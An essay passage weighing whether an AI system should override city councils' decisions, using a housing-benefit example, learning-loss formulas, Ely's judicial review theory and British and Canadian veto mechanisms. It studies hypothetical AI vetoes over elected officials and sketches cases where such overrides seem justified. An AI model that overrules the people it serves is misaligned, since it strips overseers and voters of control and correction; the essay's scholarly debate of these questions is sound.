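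But both points assume that the single algorithm is about as good as each of those it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan also describe a way to avoid both problems, which is to combine all the different algorithms into one "ensemble". This could do at least as well as the separate algorithms did, though it is unclear whether it would be practical. So the harm comes from losing variety, which a single system could in principle preserve.

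### States as laboratories

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to start an ice-making business and let the state refuse one if existing firms already met the demand. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try a new policy without putting the rest of the country at risk, and that the Court should be very reluctant to stop it.

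The law protected existing ice-makers from competition, so the Court may well have been right about the ice business. Brandeis argued that other states could watch what happened in Oklahoma and copy the law or avoid it, and that judges who blocked such experiments might do the whole country serious harm. His argument did not depend on the law being a good one.

A single AI that reviewed every city's rules would be much more thorough than the Court. Suppose 20 cities are considering paying housing benefit directly, and each, left to itself, has a 10% chance of trying it. The chance that at least one will try it is then 88%, and the others can learn from its results. If the same AI blocks the rule in all 20, there are no results to learn from. The AI may be right that a trial would do more harm than good in any given city, but the harm would fall on that city alone, while up to 20 could use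 the results.

Real states may run too few experiments even when nobody blocks them, because each has a reason to wait for another to take the risk. Those that do experiment often fail to measure the effects properly, and their neighbours may ignore the results. Governments can learn from each other, as they did when the reminder letters spread from Peru to Brazil, but cities don't always act even on the results of their own trials.

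Local variety also harms some people. Brandeis wrote about protecting the rest of the country from a failed experiment, but the people living where it is tried, such as the 40 households in the housing example, have no such protection.

### How far the models fit councils and agencies

The knowledge-collapse model fits a benefits office fairly well. Its staff decide many cases and learn something from each about how tenants and landlords behave. They pass this on through training, office manuals and talk at lunch. If an AI recommended an answer for every application, they might stop asking why so many tenants from one estate were falling behind on rent. The office would notice what it no longer knew only when someone had to rewrite the manual.

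The basic model fits a legislature less well. A citywide housing rule depends mostly on general knowledge, which the model's AI lacks. An AI with better knowledge than the council of how landlords would react to direct payments would have a great deal of this general knowledge. It could share that knowledge, and councillors might then understand housing better than before, but blocking the rule without giving reasons would add nothing to what they know.

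The people in the model also have simpler motives than councillors, who may study housing to win an argument, to impress voters or because they care about their tenants. Officials may also have a legal duty to investigate a question before deciding it. These motives and duties probably make officials' effort less elastic than it would have to be for total collapse to occur in the model.

In another respect the model may understate the danger, because its AI only advises. People combine the AI's recommendation with what they have learned themselves, so a moderately accurate AI leaves them some reason to keep learning. If the AI's answer always replaced theirs, they would have no reason to learn, even if the AI were only slightly better. Councillors would still have a reason to learn about any questions the AI left to them.

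Legislatures also produce general knowledge on purpose. A council committee that holds hearings on direct payments collects evidence from landlords, tenants and debt advisers, and usually publishes it. Other cities can still use that evidence if the AI blocks the rule after the hearings, but councillors who come to expect the block may not hold hearings.

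## Would a far-sighted AI avoid these costs?

A capable AI ought to be able to predict that councillors will stop holding hearings if they expect it to block their rules. It could count the lost hearings against overriding, along with the housing officer's abandoned research and whatever the city would have learned from the rule. If it weighed all of this correctly, it would let the rule stand whenever those losses were larger than the harm the rule would do, so its overrides could not leave the city worse off.

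### Counting what people would have learned

Suppose that an override prevents *g* evictions at once. Because people learn less, later decisions cause *ℓ* extra evictions in every year that follows. Suppose also that the AI gives each year a weight of *δ* compared with the year before, where *δ* is slightly less than 1. The later loss is then

*ℓδ* + *ℓδ*² + *ℓδ*³ + … = *ℓ* · *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

and the AI should override only if *g* is larger than this. The table shows the result for an override that prevents 10 evictions now and causes 0.2 a year afterwards.

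| Weight on the next year (*δ*) | Years until an eviction counts half as much | Later loss | Should the AI override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 23 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 34 | 9.8 | Yes, barely |
| 0.99 | 69 | 19.8 | No |

Two AI systems could agree on every fact about this override and still disagree about whether to proceed, because one used a weight of 0.97 and the other 0.99. The original housing example is just as sensitive to the weight. Three extra evictions a year for twenty years come to 60 if every year counts equally, 44 at a weight of 0.97 and 37 at 0.95. The override prevents 40, so its benefit exceeds the long-run cost only at 0.95. Choosing the weight means deciding how much the interests of future residents should count, which is a political question that can't be settled by forecasting.

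The formula also gives an absurd result if the AI is patient enough. As *δ* approaches 1, the later loss grows without limit, so an AI that counted all years equally would never override anyone if it expected doing so to cause even a tiny permanent loss. For example, it would let a council cause a thousand evictions to avoid one extra eviction every century.

The problem is mostly the assumption that the loss is permanent. A city may later get the knowledge it misses this year from somewhere else, and the people who would have learned the lesson eventually retire. If the loss shrinks by 10% a year, the later loss in the bottom row of the table falls from 19.8 to about 1.8, and the override is easily worthwhile. The duration of the loss is therefore at least as important for the AI to know as its initial size.

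### Whether anyone could estimate the loss

The AI can check a forecast of evictions against what happened in other cities. It is much harder to check *ℓ*, the difference between how well a city governs itself after an override and how well it would have done without one. The obvious way to measure it would be to choose at random which bad rules to block in many cities and then compare the councils' later decisions.

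That would take a lot of cities. Suppose annual evictions have a standard deviation of 5 across otherwise similar cities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 evictions a year at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 9,800 cities in each group. Twenty years of data would reduce this to about 490, but only if the random variation in each city's evictions were independent from year to year. Meanwhile, the AI would be deliberately letting some bad rules through.

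A very capable AI might instead work out *ℓ* from what it knew about how officials and voters learn, perhaps far better than any person could. But nobody could verify its answer, and few others could be trusted to judge *ℓ* fairly. Councillors who want to keep their rules have a reason to exaggerate how much they would learn from them, and the company that sells the AI has a reason to understate it.

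An AI could also do harm by judging each override separately, even if it knew every effect exactly. Suppose a council's officers stop doing research once the council expects to be overruled, and this causes 30 evictions in total. The AI blocks twenty rules, and each block prevents one eviction. If any nineteen of the blocks would be enough to make the officers stop, no single block causes additional evictions. The AI can then correctly conclude twenty times that a block is worthwhile, and the city still has ten more evictions than if the AI had blocked nothing. To avoid this, the AI would have to judge its policy on overriding as a whole.

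The AI would then have to stick to its policy of letting officials face the consequences of their mistakes. By the time a careless rule reaches the AI, the officer's chance to research it over the winter has passed, and blocking the rule seems to do nothing but good. Officials who foresee this will not believe the AI when it says it won't intervene. The judge in Fox and Stephenson's model has the same problem, because she would sometimes do better if she could commit to never intervening. Software might be easier to bind than a judge, as long as officials could inspect the policy and nobody could secretly change it. But keeping the promise would mean letting a rule harm people the AI could have protected.

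### Mistakes that nobody can correct later

A city can learn from a mistake and still be unable to undo it. Suppose a council wants to demolish a housing estate this year. There is a 60% chance that demolition is right and produces 10 units of benefit, and a 40% chance that the city will need the homes and lose 12. On average, demolishing now gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units. Waiting a year would lose 1 unit but show whether the city needs the homes. The council would then demolish only if it didn't need them, for an average gain of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units. An AI that imposed the delay would overrule the council to let it learn. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in 1974, about building on land that nobody can later restore.

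However, almost every bad policy harms someone irreversibly. Flint switched back to Detroit's water, but this did not undo the harm to children who had already drunk lead. If a council repeals its housing rule after a year, a child who changed schools because of an eviction has still lost that year. If any irreversible harm justified an override, an AI could block nearly every policy. The AI would therefore have to consider how many people a rule would harm, how badly, and how far the city could make it up to them.

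The case for overriding is stronger when officials attack the means people use to correct them, for example by cancelling an election or closing a critical newspaper. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review on this idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought unelected judges should usually leave policy to legislators but step in when the political process could not be trusted to fix itself. This could happen when those in power blocked the ways others could replace them, or when a majority kept harming a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

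Ely's theory fits the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling against Alabama's legislative districts. The state had not redrawn them for about sixty years, and areas with roughly a quarter of its people could elect a majority in either chamber. Voters elsewhere could not correct this at the next election, because the legislators who would have to redraw the districts owed their seats to the existing ones.

The argument about learning supports this kind of override. If a council votes to cancel its next election, blocking the vote preserves people's ability to learn from mistakes and act on them, so *ℓ* is negative. With *ℓ* at −0.2 a year and *δ* at 0.99, the AI should override even if doing so causes up to 19 evictions now. The argument gives the AI no special reason to override a housing benefit rule, because voters can punish officials for it in the ordinary way.

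The two are hard to keep separate. People who lose their homes often drop off the electoral register, so an AI could describe blocking the housing rule as protecting the vote. Laurence Tribe, another legal scholar, objected in 1980 that theories like Ely's, though presented as purely procedural, depend on judgments about which rights matter and which groups deserve protection. An AI that protected elections would have to make those judgments too.

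If the AI misjudged these costs, the mistake would be unusually hard to correct, because the AI would be interfering with the elections voters might otherwise use to remove it. Innerarity (2024) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, that the damage is often difficult or impossible to undo once an AI technology is in use. By contrast, Ely's judges eventually retire, and the legislators they overrule can try to amend the constitution.

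### Who pays for the lesson

The test counts total evictions, regardless of who is evicted. If the council's rule goes ahead, about 40 households, most of them poor, lose their homes. The councillors learn something about housing policy, but the tenants who benefit from their better decisions in ten years will mostly be other people. Similarly, in the South Asian forestry groups, women spent extra hours looking for firewood because of rules men had made.

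Medical researchers have long faced this problem. The Belmont Report (1979), an American government commission's statement of principles for research on people, warned against selecting subjects from groups such as welfare patients simply because they were easy to find or in no position to refuse. By that standard, a city should not test its ideas about rent arrears on the residents least able to object.

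A council that adopts a rule in good faith can say it isn't experimenting on tenants, because it expects them to benefit. If it is wrong, it has made an honest mistake. A far-sighted AI that predicted 40 evictions, and allowed the rule because the council would learn from them, would knowingly be using those households to teach other people a lesson. Counting later effects may help the AI total the harms and benefits correctly, but it would also have to justify using people in this way.

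A council is least likely to learn from the suffering of people with the least political voice. Besley and Burgess found that Indian states where fewer people read newspapers or voted did less about droughts and floods. If there is only a 10% chance that the council will hear about the evictions and act on them, it learns on average a tenth as much from letting the rule run. In the last row of the table, the later loss then falls from 19.8 to about 2, and the AI should override. The argument from learning is therefore weakest where a rule harms people whom nobody listens to, and Ely's concern for minorities supports the same conclusion.

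Overrides can also harm people with little voice, and this harm is less visible. If the AI wrongly blocks a rule that would have helped poor tenants, they lose a benefit they will never know they could have had. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss who should choose an AI's values in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They consider it plausible that experts have biases that would put some groups at a disadvantage. People who had a say would be unlikely to choose values that put themselves at a disadvantage. But Steingrüber and Baum add that defenders of democracy must estimate how large the risk from experts is and explain why voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests.

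Tenants might also agree to take part in a trial if the city promised to cover their arrears. That would largely answer the objection. The next section discusses such design choices.

### Letting AI collect the evidence

An AI might also make up for the lost learning by doing some of the learning itself. If it could read every complaint, court record and rent account in the city, it might notice a failing rule months before the councillors did, and tell them.

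Ordinary public correction can be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how Americans took 20 years to change the system for allocating donated kidneys, which some people had thought unfair to the elderly. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in repeated consultations, and many of them praised the new formula.

The same paper discusses an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the winning drafts to the group. Members then rank the drafts themselves and criticise the favourite,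 and the system uses their comments to write a new set of drafts.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Discussions with the AI mediator also reduced disagreement within groups, but unmediated discussions did not. But the AI was no better than the human mediators at including the minority's position. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system.

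These experiments were about finding agreement, and none of them tested whether a group could find out that a policy had failed. A council could use the same method to check a new rule by asking tenants about it six months after it took effect. It would want to hear from many more people than were in the experiments' groups, which had at most five members.

Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, then combine the clusters. People could check the result at every stage, which they could not easily do if the AI summarised all 1,000 opinions at once.

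Rare but important information might be lost at the first stage. Suppose the landlords of 30 of the 1,000 residents have started demanding rent in cash. If the city assigns seats at random, about 74 tables will have none of these tenants, 23 will have one, and three will have two or more. The council will hear about the cash only if some of those 26 tables decide that one or two people's experience is worth passing on. The machine may help, because in the original experiments it gave minority views more than their share of weight after people had criticised its drafts. But it may not do so when it is combining the views of whole tables.

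People also have to find time to deliberate. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't reduce the work of reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are sceptical of such representatives even if they work well. These systems usually predict a person's views from answers she has already given, so they treat her views as fixed and give her no chance to change her mind by arguing with someone who disagrees. The representatives would also be poor at reporting new facts. If Teresa, the tenant who went to every meeting, set hers up in March and her landlord started asking for cash in May, it could not report this unless she updated it.

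### Noticing when the AI is wrong

A city would have trouble discovering an AI's mistakes if it relied on that AI both to overrule the council and to report what residents thought. If the AI blocked a good rule because it misunderstood how landlords behave, the same misunderstanding might lead it to dismiss tenants' complaints about the old rule.

Lazar and Manuali describe a weakness in language models that would make this worse. When models summarise many comments, they tend to report common points and miss unusual ones that matter more, such as a warning from a few people that a policy would seriously harm them. In one test on public comments about AI policy sent to an American government agency, models often changed what people had meant in small but significant ways. This evidence comes from models of 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Civil servants also misread submissions,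 but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out, whereas one model repeats its mistakes in every consultation for which governments use it.

A second AI could check the first, but only if it made different mistakes. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose five of every 100 overrides are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of those errors leaves two uncorrected, while a similar model with the same blind spots might catch only 10% and leave four or five. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a test called CounselBench, in which language models and human experts judged other models' answers. The language models consistently rated the answers too highly and overlooked safety problems.

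AI can also help people do the checking. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible problems. Zaghouani proposes a way for someone to check whether a group statement reflects what she said. The system would rewrite the statement without her contribution and identify which parts changed, and she could then challenge any clause that misrepresented her. He presents this as a plan for others to test and has no results yet.

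All these checks work only if people know enough to use them. A tenant can easily see whether a statement mentions cash payments, but it takes years of experience in housing to see that a forecast of evictions has left out how landlords will respond. A city may lose people with that experience if it stops letting them make decisions. An AI that improved feedback would therefore work best in a city that had kept its experts, which makes it a weaker substitute for them than it first appears.

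The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on organised deliberation and selection by lot. It recommends studying lasting publics instead, and how they shape what people do together. The few hundred residents who follow housing policy from year to year are one such small public. The council could learn what they think today from a well-run afternoon with an AI mediator, but that might do little to keep them interested for the next ten years.

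### Whether political questions have fixed goals

So far the AI has had a clear aim, because the council and the AI both want fewer evictions. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that most political questions don't have such a clear aim. Innerarity (2025) writes in *Governance of Algorithms* that algorithms pursue objectives somebody has already set, and contribute little to setting them. His example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City, which could give as many families as possible the school they want or aim for a social mix in each school. An algorithm can do either very well, but people have to argue about which one they want.

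In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2024), Innerarity makes the stronger claim that AI is unable to take over politics, whether or not it should. This is harder to accept now that a language model can set out the case for each school policy and suggest a compromise that neither side had considered. Models can clearly contribute to arguments about goals, but they don't have the right to settle them for everyone else, however capable they are.

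Innerarity mainly emphasizes legitimacy. He thinks democracies tend to make better decisions than other systems, but that their legitimacy comes from citizens having the final say, however well they use it. If he is right, it would be wrong for an AI to overrule the council even if the city lost no knowledge as a result.

However, he also has a point about learning. In the UNESCO report, he says predictive algorithms are conservative because they assume the future will repeat the past, and he wants a society's goals to stay open to challenge. Dewey thought people revise their goals partly by living with a policy. They cannot do that if an AI has blocked the policy.

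Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information, understand official documents and talk to one another. They argue that people with opposing interests need a way of deciding that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting within constitutional limits meets these conditions, and they doubt that language models ever will. A group that loses because of a model's verdict can't reproduce the verdict or rule out tampering, so it has less reason to accept the result than a group that loses a vote and can see the count.

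A visible count also lets the losers see what they need to change. Councillors who lose by 12 votes to 9 know that they need to win over two colleagues, and probably which two. If an AI blocks their rule for reasons they can't understand, they don't know what to change. An AI that explained exactly which evidence would alter its decision would largely solve this problem, and might be more informative than some judges. The councillors would still need to be able to tell whether the explanation was true.

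### What would remain if the AI were better at everything

Suppose an AI met all these objections by estimating later effects correctly, compensating anyone harmed in a trial, and leaving citizens better informed. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, asks what would still be wrong with letting it rule. He imagines an AI more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group, and argues that the most popular objections to rule by the knowledgeable do not apply to it.

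A well-known objection to epistocracy is that the people who know most about politics are not typical of everyone else. Ingham and Wiens develop a general version in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing voters for their competence will often produce a biased electorate. An educated electorate might know more about economics, for example, and less about living on housing benefit. The objection seems weaker against an AI, which doesn't belong to any social group and, in Donahue's case, gets better results than everyone together. But the people who build the AI and choose what counts as correct may be no more typical than an educated electorate. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the same reasoning applies to democracies, so the objection may not be specific to epistocracy.

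The remaining cost, in Donahue's view, is that a people ruled in this way would have too little chance to build up a record of moral achievement. He means the achievements of the people as a whole, not those of individuals. When a country abolishes slavery after decades of argument, its citizens can see abolition as something they did together. If an AI had imposed it, the law might have been the same, but they could not have taken credit for it.

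The example is also uncomfortable for the argument, because an AI that imposed abolition thirty years earlier would have freed people who instead died as slaves. They had little reason to care whether their owners' descendants could feel proud. The 40 households might say the same about the council's housing policy. Donahue's argument is more persuasive where the stakes are lower, or where the people harmed will also share in the achievement.

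An AI that overruled officials only occasionally would also leave a people plenty of other things to achieve. The objection is strongest against an AI that decides the hard moral questions and leaves people the easy ones.

The loss that concerns Donahue is separate from *ℓ* because it does not make anyone's later decisions worse, so preserving feedback may do nothing to prevent it. An AI could try the council's housing rule on a few volunteers, publish every result, and then impose whichever rule had worked better. The city would learn all it needed to know about paying tenants directly, but its residents would not have decided anything.

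## Ways to intervene that keep feedback alive

An AI could intervene in the housing-benefit rule in at least five ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows whether people could still see what the rule did, tell who was responsible, and reverse the decision.

| What the AI does | Would the city see how the rule works? | Who answers for the result? | How can the council get its way? |
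|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a forecast | Yes, from April | The council | It already has |
| Refuses to run the payments, while clerks still can | Yes, perhaps a few weeks late | The council | It asks the clerks |
| Delays the rule for six months | Yes, from October | The council, except for the delay | It waits |
| Blocks the rule unless the council votes again to lift the block | Only if the council lifts it | The council, once it has voted on the block | It holds a recorded vote |
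| Blocks the rule for good | No | Whoever gave the AI this power | It changes the law or replaces the system |

Publishing a forecast preserves the most feedback but gives tenants the least protection. Still, the benefit of an override should include only the harm that advice would not have prevented. If the forecast would lead councillors to drop the rule half the time, advice alone would prevent 20 of the 40 evictions on average, and an override would prevent only 20 more. When councillors drop the rule, the city learns nothing about direct payments, but the councillors have at least weighed the forecast, and voters can ask them why they followed it.

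Revel and Pénigaud (2025) would keep AI at this level when it reports what the public wants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* compares several ways of measuring public opinion. A poll takes a sample to stand for everyone, while programs such as Polis look for statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse. Each method assumes a different idea of what represents the group, and they argue that there is no public will independent of these choices. They would therefore use the results as guidance, not as binding decisions. An AI that overruled a council by appealing to what residents really wanted would have settled the disputed question of what represents them just by choosing a method.

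Refusal preserves feedback only if the city pays for an alternative, such as keeping two clerks who rarely have anything to do. A delay is cheaper. Starting the rule six months late would cut the 40 extra evictions to about 20 in the first year, assuming they are spread evenly, but it would prevent later ones only if somebody used the time to improve the rule. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without its consent. The Commons has done so only a handful of times since 1911, because one side nearly always gives way first.

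### Declarations that leave the law in force

British courts have long objected to laws they cannot block. Under section 4 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The statute stays in force, even against the person who won the case, and neither the government nor Parliament has to act, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025). These declarations are advice by the test used for the housing rule, although lawyers often group them with weak forms of judicial veto.

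Courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025, and appeals overturned 13 of them. Of the other 50, 27 led to a change in the law, 11 of them through a special order that lets ministers amend a statute. Parliament had changed the law before the ruling in five cases. The government dealt with one by various measures, and 17 were unresolved. Nine of those 17 came from a dispute over one law about the legacy of the Northern Ireland conflict. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the government's appeal in that dispute in May 2026, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2026), so a newer count would differ.

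The declaration settled by "various measures" was made in 2007 and concerned the ban on convicted prisoners voting. In 2011 MPs voted by a large majority to keep the ban, and the government later made only small changes. So Parliament can refuse to do what the judges suggest, though it very rarely has.

People harmed by a law have to keep living under it while politicians consider their response. A 2022 law allowed police to arrest Travellers who returned within 12 months to land they had been told to leave. The ban on returning had previously lasted three months, which was also the longest anyone could stay on an official transit site. Wendy Smith, a Romany woman, challenged the change, and in May 2024 the High Court accepted that it left people like her with too few lawful places to go. The Ministry of Justice reported in December 2025 that the government was still working on its response.

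Waiting for evidence can also prolong the harm. Civil partnerships were once open only to same-sex couples, and ministers wanted to see how same-sex marriage affected demand before deciding whether to extend or abolish them. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this did not justify continuing the unequal treatment, and the government opened civil partnerships to opposite-sex couples the next year. A council that wants to keep a harmful rule in place to learn from it would also face the question of how long it may make people wait.

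### A veto that legislatures can lift

Canadian courts can strike down laws that breach the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But section 33 of the Charter, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a province keep a law in force despite some Charter rights. Each use expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. No legislature can sit for longer than that, so voters get an election before any renewal.

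In a dispute over shop signs, section 33 worked much as its defenders hope. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Quebec's requirement that commercial signs be only in French. Quebec used section 33 to keep the requirement for outdoor signs. In 1993, as the five-year limit on that use approached, it passed a new law that allowed other languages as long as French was the most prominent. A United Nations committee had also criticised the old law that year, so the time limit was probably not the only reason for the change.

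More recently, provinces have used the clause before any court has ruled on the law. Quebec did this in 2019 with Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have since used the clause for laws affecting transgender youth, striking workers and political advertising, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

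If the clause also stopped courts from examining such a law, the public would never hear whether judges thought the law breached anyone's rights. According to the law firm Blakes, Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the clause does stop courts from doing this. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in August 2025, according to Langlois' *UR Pride case* (2026).

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) explains that four of the seven judges thought a court may declare that a law infringes Charter rights even while section 33, the notwithstanding clause, keeps it in force. The other three thought this would draw courts into giving abstract advice. The court made no declaration in this case because one of the four, Justice Martin, would have struck down the ban on religious symbols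 under another section and so thought a declaration unnecessary. Mach's *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges to laws that use the clause.

A city could combine these ideas by letting the AI block the housing rule, letting the council lift the block for a fixed period by a recorded vote, and keeping the forecast on the public record either way. The city might learn more from this than Canada does from section 33, because a council that set aside a forecast of 40 evictions could count how many followed. Nothing that happens after a legislature sets aside a court's ruling can prove whether the law violated a right.

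But reversal by vote gives little protection to people who are always outvoted. Muslim women who wear headscarves cannot teach in Quebec's public schools while wearing them, and they are a small share of the province's voters. Quebec renewed its use of the clause in 2024, and the next renewal is due in 2029. The chair of the school board that led the challenge told CityNews that he wants to make the law an issue at every provincial election.

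### Whether legislatures answer back or comply

In 1997 the legal scholars Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell argued that courts and legislatures in Canada were having a dialogue. They found that after a court struck down a law, the legislature usually passed another that pursued the same aim less restrictively. Two years later, Christopher Manfredi and James Kelly replied that many of these new laws simply did what the court had asked. They thought it was a dialogue only if the legislature could also act on its own interpretation of people's rights.

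The philosopher Jeremy Waldron saw another problem with section 33. Its wording makes a legislature that uses it appear to be setting rights aside, when the legislature may sincerely disagree with the judges about what those rights require. For example, the political scientist Emmett Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, reads Quebec's decision to use the clause as an implicit admission that Bill 21 was unconstitutional. By contrast, Danielle Smith, the premier of Alberta, said the clause exists so that elected legislatures can have the final word, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law*.

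The British figures are consistent with both sides of the argument. Ministers change the law after most declarations of incompatibility, perhaps because the judges convince them, or perhaps because refusing would look like contempt for human rights. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh thinks refusing is so politically damaging that declarations come close to binding Parliament in practice.

The same ambiguity would arise with an AI. If it usually has the better answer, councils that think carefully should accept most of its blocks, so a low rate of lifting would not show that they had stopped thinking. Which blocks they lift would be more informative. A council that lifts one block in twenty, mostly where the forecast was close, is probably reading the forecasts, but one that has lifted none in ten years may hold the power only formally, which would make the reversible override final in practice.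 The wording used to lift a block should let the council record that it disagrees with the forecast, without making it declare that it accepts 40 evictions.

### Scoring forecasts against results

A forecast helps people judge the AI only if somebody records it before the results come in and checks it afterwards. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a rule will cause at least 20 extra evictions, and a housing officer gives 30%. If the rule does cause that many, the AI scores 0.04 and the officer 0.49. If it doesn't, the AI scores 0.64 and the officer 0.09.

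One rule is little evidence of who forecasts better, but when the forecasts are far apart, the better forecaster becomes clear fairly quickly. If the AI and the officer repeated these forecasts for ten similar rules and the true chance was 80%, the AI would have the better score 97% of the time. Small disagreements take much longer to settle. If the AI said 60%, the officer said 50%, and the true chance was 60%, the AI would be ahead only 63% of the time after ten rules and about 82% of the time after 100. Few councils pass 100 comparable rules in a generation, so cities would have to pool their scores.

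Scoring the AI's forecasts lets people notice again when it has become less accurate. It takes little work beyond record-keeping and harms nobody directly, but people can't score a forecast about a rule that was blocked. A useful forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it, as happened with the heart-attack predictions that led doctors to prescribe drugs. The same could happen if the council responds to a forecast by hiring more debt advisers. The AI should therefore state what it assumes the council will do, and forecast what would happen with and without obvious remedies.

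### Letting some decisions go ahead

A city can find out what the AI's blocks prevent by letting a few of the blocked decisions go ahead. Suppose officers decide case by case whether to pay a tenant directly, and the AI blocks 1,000 direct payments a year. It predicts that 10% of these tenants would fall seriously behind if they handled the rent themselves, against 4% otherwise. The city could choose 100 of the cases by lottery and let the officer's decision stand. If the AI is right, about ten of these tenants will fall behind, six more than if the payments had been blocked. If direct payment does no harm, about four will fall behind, and the chance of ten or more is below 1%. The city would have a good idea within a year whether the blocks were worthwhile.

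The lottery would also give officers a reason to keep investigating. In the simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the officer found the answer 4% of the time when the AI had it in 95% of cases. If a share *r* of her choices goes ahead anyway, her best level of effort becomes *b* · (1 − *E* + *rE*). With *b* = 0.8, *E* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.1, that is about 12%, which is about three times as high but still far below the 80% she managed alone.

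A citywide rule is harder to test like this. Suppose the city has 20 wards, each with about ten evictions a year, and tries direct payment in two of them. The forecast implies four extra evictions in those two wards, but their normal total of 20 could easily vary by four or five from year to year. The city would learn more from arrears, which are much more common than evictions and appear sooner. Landlords who own homes in several wards also might not change how they treat tenants if the rule covers only two.

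The tenants in the reserved cases bear the harm if the officials are wrong. The city can reduce that harm by asking for volunteers, choosing half of them by lottery for direct payment, and promising to cover any arrears. If 200 people got direct payments and 10% fell behind by £1,500 each, the promise would cost £30,000. Landlords would also have no reason to evict anyone over arrears, so the trial could show how well volunteers manage rent, but not how landlords would respond without the guarantee. An AI would have good grounds for keeping a case out of the lottery if, for example, it strongly expected deaths.

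Another way to let most decisions go ahead is to have the AI review a decision only when someone challenges it, as in tennis. A tenants' group might get three challenges a year and keep any that succeeded. Officials would still decide almost everything, and most of their rules would take effect, so people could see the results. But this only works if somebody notices the mistake. Tennis players let most wrong calls stand even though they saw the ball land, and tenants would have to challenge a rule before it had any effect. Groups with lawyers would probably use their challenges better than tenants who had never read a council paper.

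### Expiry dates and public reasons

If a block expires after two years, its supporters have to argue for renewing it. Officials who want the rule would otherwise have to find a majority to remove the block. The drawbacks are repeated work and some uncertainty, since landlords may not know whom the city will pay next spring. If the block lapses and the council was wrong, the tenants still suffer the evictions, only two years later.

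Expiry dates don't produce evidence by themselves, so if nobody has tried direct payment in the meantime, the AI will make much the same forecast after two years and renew the block. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly, and the last three did not lapse until 2020. A block is more likely to be properly reconsidered if a small trial has to finish before the block comes up for renewal. The AI's own authority could expire too, so each newly elected council would have to decide whether to keep it. Voters would then know which councillors had given the AI its power.

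If the AI publishes its reasons for blocking a rule, people can learn from the block even though the rule never takes effect. The AI might explain that most of the 40 evictions would affect tenants who wait five weeks for their first payment. The council could then shorten the wait and pass the rule again, and debt advisers elsewhere could use the same information.

The explanation has to describe what drove the forecast, and readers may not be able to tell whether it does. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI to rationalise political outcomes after the fact, and a fluent system could write a convincing justification for almost any decision. A reason is more useful if it includes a claim that others can check, such as how many tenants currently have less than five weeks' rent in savings. If the AI is wrong but persuasive, the people who would have gained from the rule may never object.

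### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. Under these documents, a model that disagrees with its instructions is mostly limited to giving advice or refusing.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude may object to an instruction, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but should not resist through deception, sabotage or deliberately poor work. Anthropic wants Claude's objections to be aimed at avoiding participation, not controlling the outcome, and warns that even a refusal can be unsafe if Claude uses it as leverage. It also wants to be extremely cautious about giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody can take back, which would include a final veto over a council.

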